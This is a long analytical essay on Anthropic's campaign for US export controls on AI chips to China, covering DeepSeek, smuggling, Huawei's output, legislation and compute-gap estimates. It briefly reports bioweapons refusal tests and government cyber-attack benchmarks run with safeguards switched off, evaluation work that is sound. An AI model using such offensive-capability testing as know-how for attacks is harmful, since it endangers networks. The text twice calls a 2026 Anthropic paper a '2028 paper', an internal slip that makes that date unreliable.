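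- In a unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have it, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and so the main factor in which of the two worlds would come about. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that he thought the United States could be at most two years ahead, and that he hoped it might spend perhaps six months of that lead making its own AI safe.

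### Objections at the time

Some critics accepted most of Amodei's economics but rejected his politics. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* also judged DeepSeek's advantage temporary and its true cost much higher than the published figure. But its writer noted that American companies also put AI to military use, and that OpenAI had already partnered with Anduril, a defence company. Given only the two worlds, he would reluctantly choose the American one. He asked why nobody was considering a third, in which countries chose not to weaponize AI and America began with its own companies. In answer to Schneider, Amodei said that two rival powers will race by default. He thought only truly convincing evidence of danger to all of humanity might change that, and he said such evidence did not yet exist.

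Accounts also differ on how much the controls had hurt DeepSeek. Amodei wrote that the company was not substantially shorter of resources than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its inventiveness. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* recounts that DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His complaint supports Amodei's belief that chips are the scarce ingredient, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim about DeepSeek's resources. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also concludes from V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. Amodei could accept this, since he wanted to keep China from getting millions of chips and did not expect to stop every good model.

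Schneider also raised Nvidia's argument that if it sells fewer chips to China, Huawei will gain customers and improve. Amodei thought this was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but called that period "almost irrelevant" because the critical years would be 2026 to 2030 at the latest.

Schneider also reminded Amodei of his earlier view that a state can steal a model's weights if it makes the theft its top priority. Amodei replied that protecting the best models for two years would be very hard but possible, with help from the American government and from the models themselves. The essay is weak on this point because it treats chips as the deciding factor and never discusses theft. Running a stolen model at scale would still take many chips, so export controls would limit the damage, but America would no longer be the only country with such a model.

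### The bioweapons test

In the same interview, Amodei said Anthropic had run its national-security tests on DeepSeek's models. Some of these tests check whether a model will give information about biological weapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in a textbook. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against giving such information. He added that he did not think current models were literally dangerous in this way, but that models might become so later that year or the next.

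Amodei did not tell Schneider which DeepSeek model he meant, how many questions Anthropic had asked, how it had graded the answers, or which other models it had tested. In a March 2025 submission, Anthropic told the White House that R1 would give information about biological weapons even to users who expressed harmful intent, according to The Decoder. Anthropic again accepted that this was not an immediate threat.

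The lack of blocks means that DeepSeek's model did not refuse requests, which is separate from how much dangerous information it could provide. A model that refuses nothing but can provide little of use to an attacker would do badly on such a test without being very dangerous, and Amodei's caveat suggests that this roughly describes DeepSeek. Refusals also matter less in an open-weight model, since users can remove them. With later and stronger open models, the greater worry is the information they can provide.

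DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and used them to train software that scored R1's responses. But it used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. R1 could still have answered every question Anthropic asked about biological weapons despite this training.

### Amodei's forecasts and DeepSeek's later models

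DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in 2026, and the larger one, V4-Pro, fits Amodei's claim that companies spend their savings on bigger models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), both more than twice the figures for V3. With a million tokens of text in view, it needs only 27% as much calculation for each new token as its predecessor, V3.2.

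Amodei's forecast about the crossover point looks worse. He expected that several companies would soon be unable to produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best American models by about three to six months on reasoning tests. It also rates two other open models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, about level with V4-Pro on tasks where a model acts for a user. In January 2025 Amodei had judged V3 level with American models 7 to 10 months older. Developers may choose tests that suit their own models, but even Anthropic claimed a lead of only "at least several months" in May 2026.

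Amodei told Schneider that DeepSeek could stay near the frontier only if it got chips on a much larger scale. It did stay near the frontier. It may have bought, rented or smuggled those chips, or needed fewer than he thought. It may also have copied part of its ability, as Anthropic alleged in February 2026.

Amodei also wrote that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". DeepSeek tested one technique for running V4 faster on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training the V4 models, the stage after pretraining, on Huawei's Ascend machines. Neither shows that Huawei's chips can handle the heaviest work. Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. But if developers spend billions on reinforcement learning, as Amodei predicted, post-training will need far more compute, and Huawei's ability to do it will matter more.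 Amodei had estimated that Chinese chipmakers would need 10 to 15 years to catch up, but he has since cut that to only a few years.

The choice between one AI superpower and two remains open, because the AI Amodei had in mind has not arrived. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei's estimate has since moved later. Chinese models trail by a few months today, which suggests that a two-year lead, the most he thought possible, is a long way off. But if he is right about what powerful AI will need, that small gap does not show that China could build it.

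### From curious researchers to accused rivals

In his essay, Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. From their interviews, they seemed to him "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", but he was concerned that they answer to an authoritarian government. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models. In the interview, he said he hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, at Anthropic or elsewhere, or at least take the risks of AI seriously. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

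OpenAI was harsher on DeepSeek that spring. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in its own submission to the White House, while Anthropic concentrated on the risk of biological weapons.

Anthropic's tone hardened within months. In June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that systems from companies like DeepSeek carry the same risks as Anthropic's without the measures that reduce them. He said the main intervention Anthropic could see was to make the models conform to Communist Party doctrine. This did not strictly contradict Amodei's kind words about DeepSeek's developers, since Clark was describing the models. But he left out DeepSeek's safety training and Amodei's caveat that the danger was not yet real.

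By February 2026, Anthropic was accusing DeepSeek of distillation attacks. Amodei's distinction between DeepSeek's researchers and the Chinese government is harder to maintain in this case, because Anthropic accused the laboratory itself.

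## Which chip controls has Anthropic asked for, and which has it got?

Between January 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic asked the US government to close almost every route through which Chinese companies get advanced computing power, including direct sales, smuggling, rented data centres and imported chipmaking machines. For much of that time, the Trump administration loosened the rules. By late 2026, the administration and Congress were tightening them again. Press accounts attribute the change to lawmakers and a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, and do not credit Anthropic.

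### Requests to a new administration

Amodei and Pottinger's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. They argued that both parties already wanted America to lead in AI, and that Trump could secure a historic advantage with strong export controls and faster development at home. Pottinger had served in Trump's first administration, which made him a useful co-author. Anthropic's submissions that spring credited that administration with laying the foundations of the chip controls, although the rules that bar Nvidia's AI chips date from October 2022, under Joe Biden.

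On 6 March Anthropic answered a White House call for ideas with a more detailed list. Its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) contains four requests about chips and another for limits on exporting some model weights.

Anthropic's most specific request was to stop sales of the H20 to China. The chip's weak computing power kept it within the rules, but its fast memory makes it well suited to generating text, because a chip must reread the model's weights from memory for each new token. This also makes it useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers.

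The other three requests concerned smuggling and enforcement. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. These countries would have to align their export rules with America's, take measures against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also wanted Washington to reduce the number of chips that many countries could buy without a licence, and to increase funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

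In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20. According to figures Anthropic cited, Chinese firms had by then ordered 1.3 million of the chips for $16 billion, on top of a million delivered in 2024. Anthropic got its main request within weeks of its submission, though the timing does not show that the submission had any effect.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the Diffusion Rule, allowed the licence-free sales that worried Anthropic. The Biden administration published it in its last days. Earlier controls had covered China and a small group of other countries. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the new rule also governed where buyers could use the chips, how they had to secure them and how they could share AI capabilities.

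The Commerce Department sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 faced few restrictions, and adversaries such as China, in Tier 3, faced strict ones. Most countries were in Tier 2, and the department capped how many advanced chips they could buy. An order for fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

In February 2025 Amodei had called the rule a "less immediate concern", according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. By late April Anthropic considered it essential. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to keep the rule, to let it take effect on 15 May as planned and to leave it in force while making any changes. Anthropic warned that a pause would give Chinese firms more time to stockpile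 chips. It proposed three changes:

- Let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres buy more chips if they sign agreements against smuggling.
- Lower the 1,700-chip threshold. A smuggler with ten shell companies could have each of them order 1,699 chips, and so obtain almost 17,000 without a licence.
- Spend more on enforcement and on monitoring where chips go.

Anthropic expected the benefits of the controls to grow over time, because restricted countries would be held to a fixed chip standard while American chips improved. It wrote that by 2027 a country using older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. That figure is hard to get from its estimate that chips double in power every two years. At that rate, a country held to the October 2022 standard would be about 5.7 times behind after five years. A tenfold gap would take more than six years, unless the permitted chips were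 well behind the best ones from the start.

Anthropic also wanted to keep AI data centres in America. It feared that they would move abroad, as the production of solar panels and batteries had, and that America would come to depend on foreign computing power. Chips and power equipment were scarce, so limits on foreign data centres would steer both towards American ones. Such limits would also have left more chips for American laboratories, including Anthropic.

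### Lobsters and baby bumps

Anthropic's blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarised its comment and mentioned smugglers hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia responded that American firms should not tell "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any company's interest, and that smuggling and the use of shell companies were well documented.

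Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out that the press had reported both stories, so Anthropic had not invented them. But according to the sources in Anthropic's comment, the woman with the false bump was carrying more than 200 Intel processors, the general-purpose kind found in ordinary computers, and Nvidia was right that nobody moves AI servers that way.

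Another of Anthropic's examples is weaker than it looks, because it almost certainly didn't involve leading AI chips. Anthropic cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through South Korea. That is about $226 a chip, while Anthropic's own figure for an H100 is more than $23,000.

The best evidence in the comment was a case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. Anthropic said the servers contained Nvidia chips and were bound for DeepSeek. Later cases have supported Anthropic's general point. By May 2026 it could cite federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional committee that some of the company's chips had ended up in China,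 according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

### The rule's withdrawal and the H20's return

The Diffusion Rule never took effect. Microsoft argued that it went further than security required. Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world as they had from China, and that Huawei was already stepping in. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to start, the administration announced it would withdraw it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* describes the withdrawal as part of Trump's undoing of Biden's chip controls.

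Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep some of the rule's provisions in whatever replaced it. They wanted incentives for companies to keep most of their frontier training computers in the United States, and strong security requirements for data centres abroad. Anthropic had asked for much the same.

In July 2025 the administration reversed its decision on the H20 as well. Anthropic objected in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which it published the day the White House released the plan. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but argued that Huawei could not make enough of them and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed.

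Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March submission. The two overlap on energy permits and the use of AI in government, for example, but other companies and officials wanted those things too. The plan also endorsed the principle of denying advanced computing power to adversaries, just as the administration was letting the H20 chip back into China.

### The H200 and Davos

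In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could send them to China. It would have served Anthropic's aim of keeping scarce chips in the United States. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

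Weeks after the bill failed, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the revenue, which gave it a financial interest in sales that its export rules had blocked.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He said America was many years ahead of China in making chips, and that the heads of Chinese AI companies blamed the embargo for holding them back. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported that he hoped the administration would change its mind.

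The comparison is poor because a nuclear weapon has a single use and is ready for it, while a chip is equipment that a buyer may use for shopping recommendations, medical research or weapons design. Selling a country machines that could help it enrich uranium would be closer to what Amodei fears, since they also have civilian uses and take years of work to produce a bomb. Even that comparison holds only if powerful AI turns out to be as dangerous as he expects.

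By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Few if any H200s were reaching China, but the administration still allowed the sales case by case, so Amodei had not persuaded it to change its policy.

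### The requests of May 2026

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic made three groups of requests. First, it asked Washington to close the loopholes on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking machines, and to spend more on enforcement. Second, it asked for action against distillation, including a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal and measures to help American laboratories share information about them. Third, it asked for efforts to promote American AI abroad.

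Anthropic's request about chipmaking machines included new detail. China is already barred from buying the most precise machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Chinese chipmakers rely on an older generation that uses deep ultraviolet light. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on those older machines and on their servicing, because they need regular maintenance and spare parts to stay accurate.

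In 2025 Anthropic wanted caps on the chips that most countries could buy and warned against building data centres overseas. In 2026 it put more emphasis on promoting American AI abroad, arguing that American systems should spread quickly so that Chinese ones could not take their place. Huang had made a similar argument against the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic can reconcile the two positions, since it always wanted secure, trusted countries to get more chips. But in its 2026 paper Anthropic gives far more weight to the danger of leaving foreign markets to Huawei, which was the main objection to the Diffusion Rule, a rule it had called essential.

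### The November rule on foreign data centres

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that requires foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. Sellers also need case-by-case licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

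The department applied the rule to chips already installed abroad as well as new ones. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that an exporter may need a licence to ship chips to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. An operator may also need one before it starts using chips it already has for such a customer. For example, a Malaysian data centre that bought Nvidia chips to serve local banks might have to ask Washington before renting a large share of them to a Chinese AI laboratory.

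In 2025 Anthropic wanted more scrutiny of sales to countries with a high smuggling risk, and in May 2026 it asked for action on foreign data centres. The rule goes some way towards both, but the government had its own reasons for issuing it. Officials were already working on the rule in the summer, and it came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Commerce Department agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

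The rule still mainly controls chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of computing power. In July Nvidia said the proposal could have "a material impact" on its business.

### How the three bills would work

The AI Overwatch Act concerns direct sales. The version introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could block them by joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version 42 to 2 in January 2026. It would have been a weak check on a determined president, who could veto the resolution, leaving Congress to find a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale.

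Negotiators have since added a ban on sending Blackwell-level chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that the ban would be permanent, but The Business Times later described it as lasting at least 18 months. The act now also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. As described, the ban would not cover the H200, the chip Amodei complained about in Davos. Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have Blackwell chips, so the ban would mainly stop him or a later president from changing course.

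Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a means of tracking their location or monitoring stocks of them. One way to track a chip is to time its replies to a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Even if tracking works, it will not reveal that a Chinese company is renting a chip that stays in Malaysia.

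The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, home to the leading toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron. The administration would then have to apply American controls to foreign companies' sales. An earlier draft would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing some of the machines they have already sold to China. The current draft would instead require them to get American permission, which may be less than Anthropic hoped for. The officials who grant permits would have a lot of discretion. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

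This bill partly addresses Nvidia's objection that chip controls help Huawei. Huawei would gain less from having the Chinese market to itself if its suppliers could not get the machines to make good chips. Whether the machines can be kept from those suppliers is part of the wider question of whether chip controls hold back Chinese AI.

### Where the bills stand

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House's version of the defence bill had no comparable provisions, so the chip measures depended on negotiations between the two chambers. In November, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions.

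On 30 November, after years of resistance, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology and signalled that it was open to limits on exports to America's adversaries, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Amodei endorsed the three bills the same day, but they had been in progress for months, so his endorsement came too late to explain their success.

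The latest news is from Thursday 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the measures in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include them. Negotiators had not yet published the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

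### Requests and outcomes

| Request | When Anthropic made it | Outcome by 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong chip controls under the new administration | January 2025 | Mixed: Washington tightened controls in April 2025, loosened them from May and tightened them again in November 2026 |
| Stop H20 sales to China | March and July 2025 | Washington restricted sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July |
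| Agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling | March and April 2025 | Washington withdrew the rule that provided for them |
| Fewer licence-free chips for Tier 2 countries | March and April 2025 | The threshold disappeared with the rule; five countries now face case-by-case licensing |
| Keep the Diffusion Rule without a pause | April 2025 | Washington withdrew it in May 2025 |
| More money for enforcement | March and April 2025, May 2026 | Anthropic was still asking in May 2026 |
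| No H200 sales to China | January 2026 | Washington still allows them case by case; Nvidia has halted shipments |
| Close off foreign data centres | May 2026 | Partly met by the November rule; the AI Overwatch Act would go further |
| Act on smuggled chips | May 2026 | The Chip Security Act is due to go into the defence bill |
| Tighter limits on chipmaking machines and servicing | May 2026 | The MATCH Act is due to go into the defence bill, with a softer rule on servicing |
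| Make clear that distillation attacks are illegal | May 2026 | A House committee had already approved a bill against distillation unanimously |
| Promote American AI abroad | May 2026 | Already the administration's policy |

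## Do chip controls hold back Chinese AI?

Export controls are a large part of the reason Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips. It is less clear how much the shortage slows their progress. American companies have several times as much compute, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. Anthropic attributes this small gap to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Critics think it shows that the controls don't work, or that they push China to build its own chip industry.

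### Huawei at 4% of Nvidia

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributes these figures to an analysis of the two companies' published plans. They match the figures in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in December 2025.

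McGuire estimated each company's total computing power by multiplying the rated speed of its chips, taken from company plans, by the number he expected it to make. For Nvidia, he started from 4.5 million chips in 2025, in line with a statement by Jensen Huang, and assumed growth of 50% a year. In his median case for Huawei, the company makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and its total computing power falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. He then doubled Huawei's chip numbers to test whether it could catch up under very generous assumptions, and got 4% and 2%. Anthropic quotes the generous case as a forecast, which understates its own argument.

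Huawei has since made more chips than in McGuire's median case. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025, twice the highest public estimate available to McGuire, and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. But those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total computing power is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

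Much of Huawei's trouble comes from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the controls cover and China makes only in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and that half use slower memory that Chinese firms can make. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is some of the clearest evidence that the controls work as intended.

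Both calculations use rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider. They also leave out other chipmakers. McGuire thinks counting them would increase America's advantage, since Google's own chips probably equalled about a third of Nvidia's output in 2025. More importantly, the 4% covers only what China makes in a year, and Chinese laboratories also use many American chips.

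### American chips in Chinese hands

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it could find, measured in H100s of equal calculating power:

| Source | H100 equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 36% |

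ChinaTalk estimates a total of about 2.8 million, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of China's models reached nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is within an order of magnitude.

Smuggling and renting, the two routes Anthropic most wants closed, account for more than half of the total. This supports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs keep up partly by getting around the controls, although the figures for these two routes are the least certain in the table.

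Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total higher, at 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a rate it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the actual detection rate is much higher, the true total is close to the known cases.

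The Supermicro case makes up about half of those known cases. According to Epoch AI, the $2.5 billion that Anthropic cites is the value of the servers sold to a front company, and the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the front company could not have used so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. In the next largest case, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of these allegations in court.

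Anthropic also cites American government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek now runs its own service on Huawei chips. Both can be true, because a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

Renting is different because it has mostly been legal. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's rental figure comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk's analyst doubted that Chinese laboratories could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that such delays should not prevent training. The objection is probably right, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. Press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance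 train their best models in Southeast Asia also support the objection.

Some analysts see advantages in leaving American cloud services open to Chinese companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out the argument that this access lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing, protects American market share and preserves leverage for later. So far the public knows very little about how much Chinese companies use these services. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

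### Eleven times more compute

Anthropic writes that if Washington tightens its restrictions, America will have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector. It attributes this figure to "one study" without giving the method. Other estimates vary widely because they count different things. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares only chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, it estimates a US advantage of 21 to 49 times, depending on the number format used to rate Nvidia's newest chips. If Nvidia could sell H200s to China without limit, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

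Public figures allow a rough check on the figure of 11. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the world has about 20 million H100 equivalents, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) places roughly 75% of AI compute in the United States. That gives the United States about 15 million to China's 2.8 million, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Without rented chips, China would have 1.8 million and the ratio would be about 8 to 1. Without rented or smuggled chips, it would be 11 to 1.

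The match may be a coincidence, but a ratio near 11 would require both better enforcement and time for the chips already smuggled into China to become obsolete. Legal sales could also undo the gain from enforcement. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the maximum H200 sales allowed under the January 2026 rule would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level.

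### How many months behind?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. This is only an indirect measure of the gap between China and America, because it relies on many of the strongest open models being Chinese and leaves out closed Chinese models. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models closed. If so, the gap between the two countries could be shorter than four months.

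The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute measures the gap from release dates, but companies sometimes use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the gap between the models the laboratories actually have could be longer.

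Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the answer depends on the test:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (people's preferences between models' web code) | 1,679 points | 1,631 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known browser flaws) | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

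The coding and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly ran the two hacking tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best American model did so six or seven times.

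Each test leaves something out. Preference scores reward web pages that people like, which is weak evidence of skill at difficult engineering. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The results also don't show how many months behind the model is. Analysts in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks", while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and probably six.

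Mowshowitz also notes that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is the largest open model so far, and thinks its practical ability is about what one would expect at that size. A preliminary score placed it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence that clever design can replace compute, since Moonshot seems to have achieved much of the improvement by building a bigger model.

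These tests don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America, with roughly ten times China's compute, can run far more AI systems as virtual employees. If that is right, America's lead in using AI could be much larger than its lead in model ability.

### Is the gap shorter than the chips would predict?

If Chinese labs rely on evading chip controls and distilling American models to keep up, they should trail American labs by less than their compute alone would predict. A rough calculation shows how much less.

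The compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If a Chinese laboratory's training methods are as out of date as its chips, its lag in years is the logarithm of the American compute advantage divided by the logarithm of 4.2. For an 11-fold advantage, the lag is 1.67 years, or 20 months.

But methods spread through published papers and open models. If Chinese laboratories have the latest methods, they also benefit from the yearly fall in training costs, which Amodei put at about four times. The yearly growth in the calculation then becomes 4.2 times 4, or 16.8, and the lag is much shorter:

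| American compute advantage | Lag with outdated methods | Lag with the latest methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (China's present access) | 14 months | 7 months |
| 8 times (no rented chips) | 18 months | 9 months |
| 11 times (no rented or smuggled chips) | 20 months | 10 months |

The measured gap of four to seven months is close to the seven months that the present ratio predicts for laboratories with the latest methods. On these assumptions, distillation may have shortened the gap a little, but it isn't needed to explain most of the gap's size. On the same assumptions, tighter chip controls would produce the 12- to 24-month gap that Anthropic hopes for only if they also slowed the spread of new methods to China.

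Anthropic expects chip controls to hold back Chinese AI because research on methods also needs compute, and will need more as AI does more of that research. This is a forecast that could prove true. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises Washington's belief that America can "lock in" its advantage. Anthropic uses the same phrase for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The calculation is crude. Amodei's figure of four includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods, so the lags in the last column are probably a little too short. The calculation also uses national totals, but a single model is limited by the largest training run that one laboratory can carry out. American compute is divided among several laboratories and many customers, so a Chinese laboratory that put most of its chips into one model could do better than the national ratio suggests.

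### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in a single year while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falls to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. Geopolitechs describes a future in which Chinese customers and software developers have settled on domestic suppliers. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei has three chip factories under construction. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

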